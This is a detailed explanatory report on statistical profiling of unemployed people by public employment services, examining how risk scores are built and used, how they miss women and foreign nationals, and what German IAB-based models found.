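# Algorithmic profiling of job seekers by public employment services: unfair allocation of support and the German IAB case

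## How employment services score job seekers

Algorithmic profiling of job seekers uses statistical models to estimate, usually when a person registers as unemployed, how likely that person is to stay out of work for a long time. Public employment services, the state bodies that register and advise unemployed people and offer them job placement and programmes, can use the estimates to decide who sees an adviser first or who gets a place on a training course. The models are built from past records, and women and foreign nationals have often fared worse in the labour markets those records cover, so researchers have asked whether using the scores to allocate help reproduces old disadvantages. Austria, Flanders, Poland and Sweden have all introduced or tested some form of profiling. German offices still rely on caseworkers, who advise job seekers and decide on support. The German evidence comes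 from researchers who built models on records from the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) to find out what effects a scoring system would have there.

Employment services ration help because they have too little of it. In Greece, where caseloads are high by international standards, the average counsellor had 665 clients in May 2024, according to *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*, a chapter from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026) reports that 62% of 32 European services cut staff between 2023 and 2025. Support programmes (training, hiring subsidies, coaching and job creation) are also expensive. Germany spent 4 billion euros on them in 2021, according to *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024). Many newly unemployed people find work without any of this help, and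 economists call money spent on them deadweight.

An employment service that wants to prevent long-term unemployment, which in Germany means unemployment of more than 12 months, has to act on a forecast of who is likely to become long-term unemployed. If it waited a year, it would know who had, but it would be too late to prevent it.

### Judgement, rules or a model

The oldest way to forecast a job seeker's prospects is to rely on a caseworker's judgment. *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019) describes how German caseworkers interview a newly unemployed person for about an hour and then class that person as easy or hard to integrate into the labour market. Caseworkers previously placed each person in one of six client profiles based on how long they expected the unemployment to last, and people in the three profiles for more than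 12 months received special support (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021, *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*). In 2016 and 2017 the German employment agency dropped the profiles but kept the estimate of how long unemployment would last. Caseworkers can consider information that isn't in administrative records, but an hour per person is expensive, and two caseworkers may judge the same person differently.

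Fixed rules are a cheaper way to allocate support. Until October 2018, the Flemish employment service aimed to reach job seekers under 25 within four months of registration and everyone else within twelve. Such rules are easy to understand and change, but they can direct support away from the people with the worst prospects. A 55-year-old in Flanders had a poorer chance of finding a job than a young person with the same schooling, yet was less likely to get a caseworker's support. The rule followed a political priority, the European Union's guarantee to young people.

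Statistical profiling replaces a caseworker's judgement or a rule with a model fitted to past records. The model weighs many characteristics at once and takes far less staff time than an interview. It can distinguish two people whom an age rule would group together, but its estimate for each is still an average over past job seekers with similar records. If migrants have on average taken longer to find work, a migrant tends to get a worse estimate. Desiere and colleagues list treating job seekers as individuals rather than as members of a group as another advantage of the model, but this is only partly true, as they acknowledge later in the same working paper.

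The United States had a working statistical profiling system by 1996 and Australia by 1998. Kern and colleagues list Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Sweden as other countries that have evaluated, tested or used such profiling. Poland is a borderline case because Desiere and colleagues class its points system as rule-based. Italy and Latvia appear in the 2019 OECD comparison, and Estonia has since joined them. Switzerland piloted several tools but adopted none nationally.

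Estimates of how common profiling tools are depend on what is counted. In an OECD survey of 41 services in 39 countries in spring 2023, 78% used some kind of profiling tool, including those based on fixed rules, and roughly one in six used a tool with artificial intelligence, mostly machine learning. A European Commission news item gives a much higher figure, with 63% of services using AI "for profiling or matching". However, the full report behind it, *Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), counts 19 of 32 services that use AI for any purpose, including chatbots and document recognition. The share that scores people with machine learning is probably a good deal smaller. Four of the 32, in Czechia, Finland, Hungary and Romania, still profile job seekers entirely in person, though Finland plans to introduce an AI tool for assessing support needs in 2027.

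### From records to a risk score

An employment service that wants a scoring model must first choose which outcome to predict. Services commonly call this outcome "long-term unemployment", but they define it very differently. Australia, Italy and the Netherlands define it as 12 months without work, Flanders and Sweden as six months, and Denmark as 26 weeks. American states predict whether a claimant will use up a 26-week entitlement to benefits. Ireland predicts the chance of moving into a job within 12 months, so a low Irish score means high risk.

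When a profiling model predicts whether people leave unemployment, rather than whether they find a job, those who leave the register because they have given up looking for work count as successes. Predicting whether people find jobs is closer to what an employment service wants, but it needs employment records linked to the unemployment register, and not every country has them.

Next the service collects records. Desiere and colleagues sort the inputs into personal characteristics such as age and gender, readiness for work (education, experience, health, care duties), motivation, and local opportunities such as the regional unemployment rate. Administrative registers hold most of this information, but measuring motivation usually requires a questionnaire. The Dutch service narrowed 550 candidate items to 20, nearly all of them questions that job seekers answer online. About 70% respond. The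 Flemish model uses more than 400 characteristics and does not ask job seekers any questions specifically for profiling. Its developers also tested data on which vacancies people clicked on, as a proxy for effort, but left these data out of the final version because they were incomplete.

The two approaches were about equally accurate, which suggests that much of what a questionnaire captures already shows up in a person's work history. A German experiment from 2014 offers similar evidence. It added data on personality, expectations and job search to a model based on register data. This improved the fit significantly, but the full model was still right only about 65% of the time.

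Analysts then take people who registered some years ago and fit a model that relates their records at registration to what happened later. The most common method, logistic regression, gives each characteristic a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a person, and converts the sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). A sum of −2 gives 12%. If an earlier long spell of unemployment has a weight of +1, the same person with such a spell has a sum of −1 and a probability of 27%. The model is easy to inspect because analysts can read the weights directly. A penalised version shrinks the weights, some of them to zero, to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

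A decision tree divides people by a series of yes-or-no questions until each branch holds people with similar outcomes; the Danish tool has nine such paths. A random forest grows many trees on random draws of the records and averages their results. Gradient boosting grows small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. These methods find combinations of factors without an analyst having to specify them, such as a lack of qualifications mattering more in one region than in another, but they make it hard to see why a person got a particular score.

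Tests by the British work ministry and the Flemish service found that logistic regression can be as accurate as machine learning. Desiere and colleagues conclude that the quality of the data determines how good a model is. A model's age also matters, because one fitted to an old labour market can still treat experience in an industry that has since declined as an advantage. The Flemish service recalibrates its model automatically, whereas a 2007 audit found that most American states did not update theirs regularly.

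When a person registers, the model uses their records to calculate a risk score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates their chance of long-term unemployment. A person who finds a job and then loses it gets a new score when they register again.

### From a risk score to support

An employment service needs an allocation rule to turn scores into eligibility for support. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form, in which the service can reach a fixed share of people, α. If the service aims to reach those at risk, the best rule is to rank everyone by estimated risk and serve those with the highest scores until capacity runs out. Under the American scheme, states for years ranked benefit claimants by their chance of exhausting their benefit and referred them to services from the top until they had filled every slot.

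Other services set fixed cut-offs. In Flanders, job seekers with less than a 35% chance of finding work within six months are placed in a red group, and those with too little data to compute a score are placed in a black group. Counsellors give these two groups priority, then turn to the orange, yellow and green groups as capacity allows. A fixed cut-off flags more people in a recession, when everyone's chances fall, while a quota keeps the number constant.

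A service can also use scores only to decide when to interview people. The Dutch service offers an early interview to people with poor job prospects, meaning a score below 50 out of 100. Everyone else starts with online services and gets an interview within six months.

These are all high-risk rules, which give support to the people with the worst prospects. A medium-risk rule gives it to people in the middle. The argument for this is that support programmes may help them more than those furthest from work, while people with the best prospects need no help. American states have been free to choose claimants from a range of scores since 2016, and Austria designed its system around the middle group. Choosing between the two kinds of rule requires knowing who would gain from a course, but the risk score only predicts who will stay unemployed.

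Employment services can use predictions to target support at people at high risk. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) examines whether better predictions or greater capacity would help a service reach a larger share of those at risk. In the paper's mathematical model, outcomes and prediction errors follow normal distributions. When the predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes and the service can reach no more people than are at risk, a small increase in capacity helps at least as much as an equal increase in the share of variation explained. Most existing systems explain about 20%. Real outcomes fit normal distributions less neatly, but the pattern also held in the records of hundreds of thousands of German job seekers. Improving the model could still be the better choice if it costs sufficiently less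 than hiring more caseworkers.

In many countries a caseworker makes the final decision. Norwegian counsellors must approve the computer's suggestion, Croatian counsellors make the final classification themselves, and Dutch counsellors can adjust a profile while talking to the client. But in Ireland and the United States, the score largely determines the timing of contact or the referral. Denmark and Sweden gave caseworkers the most discretion, letting them decide whether to use the tool. Swedish caseworkers with longer service used it less often. The Swiss pilots ended partly because caseworkers found the tool too inaccurate and did not accept it.

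Kern and colleagues wrote in 2021 that models predict long-term unemployment much better than people do, but the two studies they cited are weaker evidence than this claim suggests. In one, from the Swiss canton of Fribourg, caseworkers estimated how long each client would be unemployed, and their estimates clustered too closely around 150 to 200 days. The model did somewhat better, with about 60% of its predictions accurate, but the data only recorded durations up to 150 days, so the researchers had to impute the longer ones.

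The Swedish service's own study found that its model identified more of the people who went on to long-term unemployment than caseworkers did. The model also raised many more false alarms, so the two made about the same number of mistakes overall. The comparison is uncertain because caseworkers may already have seen the model's results, and early help may have prevented long-term unemployment for some people whom the study then counted as false alarms.

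### Counting the errors

The Swedish result shows why a single accuracy figure is not enough. An invented example with 1,000 new job seekers, 800 in group X and 200 in group Y, illustrates the separate measures. In both groups, 15% become long-term unemployed (the base rate). The service flags the 100 people with the highest risk scores.

| | Group X | Group Y | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job seekers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
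| Become long-term unemployed | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Flagged | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Flagged and become long-term unemployed | 38 | 4 | 42 |
| Selection rate | 11% | 6% | 10% |
| Precision | 43% | 33% | 42% |
| Recall | 32% | 13% | 28% |
| False negative rate | 68% | 87% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 5% | 7% |

Precision is the share of flagged people who become long-term unemployed, here 42 of 100. Recall is the share of all long-term unemployed people whom the model flagged, 42 of 150. The false negative rate is the share of that same group whom the model missed, 108 of 150. The false positive rate is the share flagged among those who find work in time, 58 of 850. With only 100 flags for 150 cases, even a perfect model could not exceed 67% recall.

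Accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, is 83% in this example, but a service that flagged nobody would score 85%. The accuracy figures that countries publish range from about 60% to 86% in the 2019 comparison, and the figure for Estonia's newer tool is 95%. These figures are therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

Researchers often prefer ROC-AUC, the probability that a random person who becomes long-term unemployed has a higher score than a random person who does not. Random scoring gives 0.5, and reported values range from 0.63 to 0.83. Kern and colleagues also use balanced accuracy and the F1 score. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of people who do not become long-term unemployed whom the model correctly leaves unflagged (61% in the example). The F1 score combines precision and recall (0.34 in the example).

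The simplest measure for comparing groups is the statistical parity difference, the selection rate of the disadvantaged group minus that of the other. For Y against X it is 6% minus 11%, or −5 percentage points. A conditional version makes the same comparison among people with the same level of schooling. The false negative rate difference is 18.3 percentage points, with the higher rate in Y, because the rule misses 26 of the 30 cases in Y and 82 of the 120 in X. Consistency applies to individuals and is high when people with similar records get the same classification.

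Both groups have the same base rate, but their members face very different odds of being missed. This can happen even when the average score for each group is correct. Suppose the records for Y contain less information, as they may for recent immigrants with short work histories in the country. The model then has little to distinguish members of Y from one another and gives most of them a score close to the average of 15%, so few score high enough to reach the top 100. In X, where the records are richer, the scores are more spread out, and more of the real cases reach the top. Such gaps in the records are common. The Austrian service had full work histories for only about two thirds of its new clients, and migrants were among those whose histories were typically incomplete.

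Equal selection rates would not fix this. If the service flagged 22 people in Y instead of 12, to match the 11% rate in X, and one in three of those flagged were still a true case, it would find seven of the 30 true cases and miss 77%.

When flagged job seekers receive extra help, the main harm is to people who need help but aren't flagged. Kern and colleagues therefore compare false negative rates and treat false positives as doing little harm. But flagging can also impose a burden, such as the sessions that flagged claimants in the United States must attend, and then it harms people who are flagged wrongly. Flemish researchers have measured how much more often this happens to job seekers of foreign origin.

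## Gender and citizenship disadvantages and how they reach the records

The records used to build a scoring model reflect earlier hiring decisions, family arrangements and migration. Women and foreign nationals in Germany face different disadvantages in the labour market, and headline unemployment figures show only part of them.

In May 2026 Germany had 2.95 million unemployed people, 6.3% of the workforce, according to the Federal Employment Agency's monthly report, *Die Lage am Arbeits- und Ausbildungsmarkt in Deutschland* (Klaus and Vallizadeh, 2026). Of these, 1.064 million had been unemployed for a year or more. The unemployment rate among foreign nationals was much higher, at 14.5% in October 2025, according to the IAB's *Zuwanderungsmonitor* (Brücker, Hauptmann and Keita, 2025). The two rates may use slightly different counts of the workforce, but that would not explain such a large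 gap. In September 2025 foreign nationals made up a third of the long-term unemployed (349,153 of 1,048,229), according to agency statistics cited in a parliamentary question, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Anteil von Langzeitarbeitslosen im Bürgergeld und in der Arbeitslosenversicherung*.

Figures that combine gender and nationality are available as 2024 averages from a government answer to parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachstand zur Langzeitarbeitslosigkeit* (2026), and from the agency's annual report on women and men, Singer and Deyerler's *Die Arbeitsmarktsituation von Frauen und Männern 2024* (2025). The last row of the table shows the number of long-term unemployed foreign nationals in the first source divided by the number of unemployed foreign nationals in the second.

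| Germany, 2024 average | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| Long-term unemployed | 433,903 | 538,078 |
| Of these, foreign nationals | 163,737 | 153,640 |
| Long-term share of all unemployed | 35% | 35% |
| Long-term share of unemployed foreign nationals | 32% | 29% |

The same calculation gives about 37% for German nationals. So foreign nationals are more often unemployed than Germans, but those on the register are less likely to have been there for a year. Many arrived recently, and older people, who make up a large part of the long-term unemployed, are probably rarer among them. A scoring system also needs the base rate among newly registered people, which a count of the register at one moment doesn't provide.

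Women's unemployment rate has been below men's since 2009, and the share of long-term unemployment is the same for both. Women are at a disadvantage once they lose a job. Singer and Deyerler report that women are less likely than men to become unemployed, but also less likely to leave unemployment for a job. They also report that women stay unemployed longer, but their figures show that women spend an average of just under 70 weeks on the register and men two weeks more. One likely explanation is that some women leave the register without finding work, for example to look after children. Some profiling models count these exits as successes.

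### Care, migration and hiring

Care duties affect women's employment most in their thirties. Among people aged 30 to 39, the share of women in work is almost 11 percentage points below that of men, compared with under 7 points for everyone of working age. In 2024, 40.4% of mothers with a child under three had a job. Half of women employees with social insurance worked part time, compared with 13% of men. In 2023, 27% of women working part time gave care for relatives as the reason, compared with 6% of men. Lone parents made up 16% of unemployed women and 1% of unemployed men. Singer and Deyerler identify lone mothers without vocational training as especially likely to become long-term unemployed, and foreign women without such training as another high-risk group.

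The effects of gender and migration on employment also interact. About 49% of foreign women of working age had a job in 2024, compared with 60% of foreign men. Among nationals of the eight main countries that asylum seekers come from, including Syria and Afghanistan, the figures were 25% and 55%. Kern and colleagues cite research showing an additional disadvantage in labour-market participation for some groups of migrant women, such as first-generation immigrants from less developed countries.

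Researchers use hiring experiments to study whether and why employers turn applicants down, because employment rates can't show this. They send applications with equivalent schooling and experience to real vacancies, some with a German-sounding name and others with a foreign-sounding name. They compare callback rates, the share of applications that bring an invitation or another positive reply. Because the researchers control everything else in the application, they can attribute a gap in callbacks to the name and what employers associate with it. The method covers only the first stage of hiring, and only jobs that people apply for in writing.

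Kern and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as consistently showing that discrimination in hiring accounts for part of the poorer prospects of women and migrants. They also cite studies in which ethnic minority men do particularly badly. This is compatible with the finding on migrant women, which concerns participation, meaning who has or seeks work, whereas the experiments measure how employers treat applicants.

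Economists distinguish two motives behind such refusals. In statistical discrimination, an employer judges a person by an assumed group average. An employer who believes that women around thirty often stop work to have children may reject a thirty-year-old woman without knowing her plans. In taste-based discrimination, or prejudice, the employer doesn't want to hire members of a group even if convinced they would do the job equally well. Experimenters can try to separate the two by adding information to some applications, such as a reference from a previous employer. If the gap shrinks, employers were probably using the name to guess at the missing information.

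Profiling resembles statistical discrimination by employers, since both rely on group averages. But an employment service can check its averages against data, while an employer may be guessing. A low estimate also leads an employer to reject an applicant, whereas it may get a job seeker a place on a training course.

### From a refusal to a record

The IAB records contain an entry for each change in a person's labour-market status, such as a new job or a registration as unemployed. Kern and colleagues condensed these entries into predictors, including the number of earlier spells of unemployment, total time in employment, and the industry, skill level and daily wage of the last job. Discrimination and care responsibilities affect these predictors, although none of them measures either directly.

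Suppose a man with a Turkish name applies for twenty jobs, and employers reject him who would have interviewed an otherwise identical applicant called Müller. The records don't include applications, so they show only that he was unemployed for fourteen months, as they would if he had never applied. When he next registers, the model treats that spell as a sign of higher risk. The forecast may be accurate, because employers may reject him again, but the record attributes the result of their decisions to him.

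A woman who stops work for several years because of care duties and does not register as unemployed has less recorded employment than a man of the same age who kept working. If she returns part time at the same hourly pay, her daily wage is lower, and a model that uses this wage without data on working time can't distinguish short hours from low hourly pay. Women also earn less when they work full time, typically 3,793 euros a month before tax in 2024 compared with 4,138 for men, a gap of 8%.

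Job type also differs by gender. Women hold 63% of mini-jobs (marginal jobs with low earnings and special tax rules) that are a person's only employment, and the IAB data record marginal employment separately. Of the jobs that ended in 2024, 37% of men's had lasted less than six months, compared with 32% of women's, partly because of seasonal work in industries such as construction. A model that treats a string of short jobs as a warning sign would therefore raise men's scores more often.

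The type of benefit a person receives also depends on their past contributions. People who have contributed enough claim unemployment insurance, and most others depend on basic income support through a jobcentre. Jobcentres look after 87% of unemployed lone parents, compared with 63% of other unemployed people. Recent refugees have had little chance to build up contributions in Germany. A variable for benefit type therefore partly measures family situation and time since arrival.

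### Why deleting gender and nationality is not enough

Deleting the gender column can still leave much of this pattern in the data, because other variables, such as the wish to work part time, act as proxies for gender. Almost a third of unemployed women look for part-time work, compared with only 7.6% of unemployed men, according to *Frauen als Schlüssel zur Fachkräftesicherung* by KOFA, a German centre that advises companies on recruiting skilled workers.

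In a hypothetical group of 450 women and 550 men, close to the German proportions, 144 women (32%) and 42 men (7.6%) want part-time work. Part-time seekers are therefore 77% female, while the other 814 people are 38% female. The example assumes, using invented figures, that 20% of women and 15% of men become long-term unemployed, and that wanting part-time work makes no difference to anyone's chances. If an analyst removes gender and fits a model using only the working-time wish, the model gives part-time seekers a score of 18.9% (35 expected cases among 186) and everyone else 16.9% (137 among 814). Part-time seekers score higher only because more of them are women, and the 42 men among them get the higher score too.

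On average the women now score 17.5% and the men 17.0%, so this one proxy has restored about a tenth of the original five-point gap. But a real model uses many variables, and some, such as last industry, are much stronger proxies for gender. Women make up 77% of employees in health and social work, while nearly nine in ten construction workers are men. Last industry, working time, wage and gaps in employment can together restore much more of the gap than any one of them alone.

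The same happens with origin. The Flemish service leaves it out of its model, but Kern and colleagues note that it correlates strongly with other predictors, such as language skills. In the German audit, leaving out gender and nationality made little difference to overall performance, as one would expect if the other variables already contained most of the same information.

Removing proxies as well is rarely a good solution, because last industry and past unemployment also help predict who will struggle for reasons unrelated to gender. Deleting gender and nationality from the data prevents auditors from calculating how often the model misses women or foreign nationals. A service could keep the two attributes for testing and leave them out of the score.

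Nationality is an imperfect measure of this disadvantage. Employers in a hiring experiment react to a name, and a German citizen whose grandparents came from Turkey can have the same name as a Turkish citizen. The records class the first as German, so an audit by nationality puts many people with immigrant parents or grandparents in the comparison group, which probably makes the measured gap smaller. The government told parliament that estimates of how many long-term unemployed people have a migration background exist only for recipients of basic income support and come from surveys. Non-binary people are even harder to identify, because the agency's statistics randomly assign people with a "diverse" or blank gender entry to female or male.

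### What the records leave out

Singer and Deyerler attribute Ukrainian refugees' slow entry into work partly to poor German, unrecognised qualifications and a lack of childcare. A model built on the IAB records has little or no direct information on these obstacles. The records do not measure how well someone speaks German, and they leave out any work a person did before coming to Germany. A nurse who registers in Leipzig after ten years' work in Kyiv has no recorded employment, like a school leaver who has never had a job.

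Information on education is also weaker for newcomers. Until April 2024 the agency's data on Ukrainians' qualifications were too poor to publish. Education entries in the IAB records are sometimes inconsistent, so Kern and colleagues used the highest level recorded before or at the start of unemployment. This works well for someone with a long series of entries, but a recent immigrant may have only one, with no earlier entry to correct it.

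Missing information can make a model less accurate for one group, because people with sparse records, like those in the invented group Y, rarely stand out as high risk. The same gap can also mean different things for different people. A 40-year-old German with no recorded employment may have been seriously ill or out of the labour market for a very long time, while the nurse has no record because she has just arrived. If Germans dominate the training data, the model will mostly apply their pattern to her, and her score may be too high. It can also be too low if her records show a good education that no employer will recognise.

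The composition of the long-term unemployed also changes over time. The share who were nationals of the eight main asylum countries rose from 1.8% in 2014 to 9.5% in 2024. A model fitted to records from before 2015 would have had few such cases to learn from, even if it predicted well for everyone else.

Self-employed people and civil servants are missing from the IAB data too. Two thirds of the self-employed are men, so this gap affects more men than women. Someone who ran a shop for ten years before registering as unemployed may appear not to have worked during that time.

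### Unfair score or reason to help

If a model accurately gives foreign women higher risk scores than German men with similar schooling, one view is that the scores identify the people the service exists to help. When support goes to those at highest risk, a woman whom employers have repeatedly rejected gets higher priority because of those rejections, whereas a model that ignored her disadvantage would rank her lower. German law already uses disadvantage to allocate support. It requires employment agencies and jobcentres to support women in line with their share of the unemployed and how badly unemployment affects them. In 2024 the resulting target for women was 37.2% of support in the unemployment insurance system, and they received 47.1%. In the basic income system the target was 46.5%, and jobcentres fell short by half a percentage point.

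However, the target depends on how one measures need. It uses unemployment rates, and women's target is reduced because their rate is lower than men's. A model that predicts who will find a job could rank women as needing more help, since they leave unemployment for work less often. Neither measure is wrong, but they would lead to different people getting course places.

The opposite view is that even an accurate score can be unfair, because it counts the effects of other people's discrimination as a characteristic of the person who suffered it. A training course does little for a qualified applicant whom employers reject because of his name. A high risk score may also lower a caseworker's expectations of him. If support is reserved for people at medium risk, that score can exclude him, although it would have given him priority under a rule that favours people at the highest risk.

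Using nationality in the score can also be criticized as unfair to individuals. Suppose two people have the same education and work history, but only one is a foreign national. If nationality raises her score, she may get a course that he does not, although he may face obstacles that the records don't cover. This conflicts with individual fairness standards, such as the consistency measure. Group fairness standards can allow it, because foreign nationals with that record may on average find it harder to get work.

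The case for using the disadvantage is strongest where a high score brings help that people want and that addresses the cause of their difficulty. It is weaker where the score brings compulsory appointments, or where the obstacle is an employer's prejudice. Even a rule that favours high scores only helps people whose disadvantage the model can detect. The nurse from Kyiv may have as strong a claim to support as anyone with a long record of German unemployment, and still get an average score.

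## Germany: predicting long-term unemployment from IAB records

The IAB in Nuremberg is the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency, Germany's public employment service. Its data centre gives outside researchers anonymised copies of the agency's administrative records. Christoph Kern, Ruben Bach, Hannah Mautner and Frauke Kreuter used these records to build the kind of models a German scoring system might use and examined whom the models would select. The agency does not use these models. When the main results came out, Kern and Kreuter were at LMU Munich and Bach was at the University of Mannheim. Kern and colleagues note that Mautner worked on the project as a graduate student at the IAB. Two foundations funded the research.

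### What German offices do now

Caseworkers in Germany still make the forecast themselves. They follow a four-phase procedure to estimate how close a person is to the labour market and how long finding a job will take, according to Kern and colleagues. In 2012 and 2013, the caseworker had to judge at the first meeting whether the client would find a job within six months, according to *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023). In 2016, a caseworker for job seekers had around 160 clients.

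Caseworkers seldom predict at that first meeting that someone will be unemployed for more than a year. Van den Berg and colleagues found that caseworkers had put fewer than 0.4% of unemployment insurance recipients over 25 in the two client profiles for people expected to be unemployed that long (Kern and colleagues count three such profiles). In the IAB records, 16.4% of the unemployment episodes that began in 2012 lasted more than a year. Those records also cover people on basic income support, who tend to have poorer prospects, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

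The agency has discussed statistical profiling since the early 2000s. Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*, write that Germany uses it "to a very small extent only", but do not describe where. There is no sign that this has changed. In January 2026 the agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2026) listed about thirty of its most important AI applications, in use or planned. One copies details from job advertisements into the placement software for staff to check, and another helps staff prepare for counselling interviews. None predicts how long a person will be unemployed. The list is not complete, so it does not rule out a small trial.

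A bill now before the legislature would keep people responsible for assessing job seekers. Under the federal government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung und Digitalisierung der Arbeitsförderung* (2026), introduced in August, the agency and the job seeker would together establish the person's skills and strengths, and anything likely to make finding work harder. Another clause would let the agency test new technologies and would make automating its procedures a goal, partly because the agency expects to lose many staff by 2032. Neither clause mentions risk scores. In its notes on the bill, the government promises to counter indirect disadvantages for women or men that arise from algorithmic bias.

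### The records and the design

Kern and colleagues used a 2% random sample of the IAB's employment biographies, which cover about 80% of the German labour force. The sample contains 62.3 million entries on 1.83 million people, with dates exact to the day. Some biographies go back to 1975, but they used only unemployment that began between 2010 and 2016. They left out earlier years because the labour market reforms of 2002 to 2005 changed how the agency supports people and what it records. They left out 2017 because the data end that December, too early to show which of that year's new episodes would last more than twelve months.

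The remaining data covered 643,690 unemployment episodes of 303,724 people. Of these episodes, 97,599 (15.2%) became long-term, and 26.1% of the people had at least one long-term episode. The researchers counted episodes rather than people because an employment service would calculate a new score each time someone registered.

The base rate of 15.2% among new registrations is far below the 35% share of long-term unemployed people on the register in 2024. The years differ, but most of the gap arises because short episodes end quickly while long ones accumulate on the register. Suppose that 85 of every 100 new episodes last three months and 15 last two years. Together they produce 615 months of unemployment, of which 180 fall after the first year of an episode. On any given day, about 29% of the people on the register would then be long-term unemployed, although only 15% of new episodes become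 long-term. A service that used the register share as its base rate would greatly overestimate a new client's risk of long-term unemployment.

Each model used 157 predictors, all known when the person registered. They cover age, education, place of residence, the last job, and the person's history of work, benefits and support programmes. Some record what the person was doing six weeks before registering. Many durations appear twice, once in full and once relative to age, since ten years of employment mean something different at 30 and at 60. The researchers left out regional unemployment rates and vacancies, which a working system would probably include, so they regard their accuracy figures as a lower bound.

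They used logistic regression, penalised logistic regression, random forest and gradient boosting. They trained one set of models on episodes from 2010 to 2014 and tested it on all 86,692 episodes that began in 2015. They trained a second set on episodes from 2010 to 2015 and tested it on the 89,710 episodes of 2016. To save computing time, they trained on a sample of 20,000 episodes from each year. They chose each model's settings by fitting it to earlier years and checking it on the next.

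Testing on a later year is closer to real use than testing on a random share of the same years, because the labour market may have changed in the meantime. But the design still gives the models an advantage that a working system would lack. An employment service scoring someone in January 2015 would not yet know which people who registered in 2014 would stay unemployed for more than a year, so it would have to train on older episodes. Because the labour market was calm in these years, the advantage was probably small.

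The researchers also trained some models only on the most recent year of data, because older data might contain more discrimination. They trained each version with and without gender and nationality, which made 16 models for each test year. They applied three allocation rules to each model, flagging the 10% of episodes with the highest scores, the top 25%, or the middle half.

### How accurate the scores are

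The ROC-AUC of these models ranged from 0.694 to 0.774. The best model for 2015, which used gradient boosting, would rank a random long-term episode above a random shorter one about 77 times in 100. Plain logistic regression reached only 0.715, probably because many of the 157 predictors overlap or add nothing. The penalised version reached 0.761.

These figures measure how well a model ranks people, but an employment service also needs to know how many people it would reach by using the model. In 2015, 146 of every 1,000 new unemployment episodes became long-term. The table shows how the best model without gender and nationality would have classified 1,000 such episodes.

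| Per 1,000 new episodes in 2015 | Flag the top 100 | Flag the top 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term cases found | 41 | 83 |
| Long-term cases missed | 105 | 63 |
| Flagged, but not long-term | 59 | 167 |
| Not flagged, and not long-term | 795 | 687 |

Picking people at random would find 15 long-term cases among 100 and 37 among 250, so the model is clearly useful. But most of the people it flags would not have become long-term unemployed. With only 100 places, the service would also miss 105 of the 146 people it wants to reach.

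Expanding the programme from 100 to 250 places would find 42 more people who become long-term unemployed. Each additional case would take 3.6 places, compared with 2.4 for the first 100 places. Whether the expansion is worthwhile depends on what a place costs and how much it helps.

The best model's precision was lower in 2016, mostly because the labour market had improved. Of the people it put in the top 10%, 37% became long-term unemployed, compared with 41% the year before. The base rate had also fallen, from 14.6% to 12.8%. The ROC-AUC was almost unchanged at 0.770, and the model found a slightly larger share of all long-term cases, 29% instead of 28%.

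Removing gender and nationality from the predictors barely changed overall accuracy. For gradient boosting in 2015, the ROC-AUC was 0.774 with or without them. Precision in the top 10% was 41.7% with them and 41.4% without, or three fewer correct flags per 1,000. The models were less accurate for foreign nationals, which these overall figures do not show.

Training on only the most recent year also reduced performance only slightly. The ROC-AUC of the 2015 gradient boosting model fell from 0.774 to 0.767, and the smaller sample may account for the drop, since the model had only a fifth as many episodes to learn from. An agency could therefore retrain its model every year on recent data. It is less clear how such a model would perform in a recession because, as Bach and colleagues point out, the period they studied contained no major economic shock.

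### Would the models beat caseworkers?

The researchers could not compare their models with German caseworkers because the sample does not include the caseworkers' forecasts. They assumed the models would do better, citing the Swedish and Swiss studies, but those studies are weaker evidence than the researchers suggest.

Van den Berg and colleagues studied 1,158 people who had become unemployed in five German regions in 2012 and early 2013, and compared three forecasts of whether each would find a job within six months. The first was the caseworker's yes-or-no judgement. The second was the job seeker's own estimate of how likely they were to find work, which they gave to an independent survey company. The third came from a random forest trained on everyone who had become unemployed in the same regions a year earlier.

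None of the three forecasts was better than the others in every respect. The job seekers were very optimistic. About 48% were completely certain that they would find a job within six months, and only 9% put their chances below half. Even so, *Predicting re-employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, found that the job seekers' answers sometimes contained information that the algorithm had missed. The caseworkers' judgements did too, though to a lesser extent.

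Bach and colleagues cite earlier research to argue that employment records implicitly capture traits such as motivation. The records may capture much of this, but a job seeker may also know about a promised job or a worsening illness that no register contains. Van den Berg and colleagues suggest adding job seekers' and caseworkers' forecasts to the algorithm's inputs, or showing the algorithm's prediction to the caseworker.

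The comparison is limited because it covers six months rather than a year, and the participants found jobs more often than the average newly unemployed person. It also puts caseworkers at a disadvantage because their yes-or-no answers cannot rank two clients who both get a "no", although a caseworker might know which of them has the poorer prospects.

### Similar accuracy, different people

An employment service choosing among these models by accuracy would find little difference between the best three. In 2016, penalised logistic regression, random forest and gradient boosting had ROC-AUC values of 0.760, 0.764 and 0.770. Bach and colleagues also examined whether the models flagged the same people. They measured the overlap between two lists with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of episodes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The table gives this overlap as a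 percentage for two pairs of models, and what it implies for 1,000 new episodes.

| Models compared | Top 100 of 1,000 | Top 250 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest and gradient boosting | 65.1% (79 on both lists) | 81.4% (224 on both lists) |
| Plain and penalised logistic regression | 54.4% (70 on both lists) | 53.9% (175 on both lists) |

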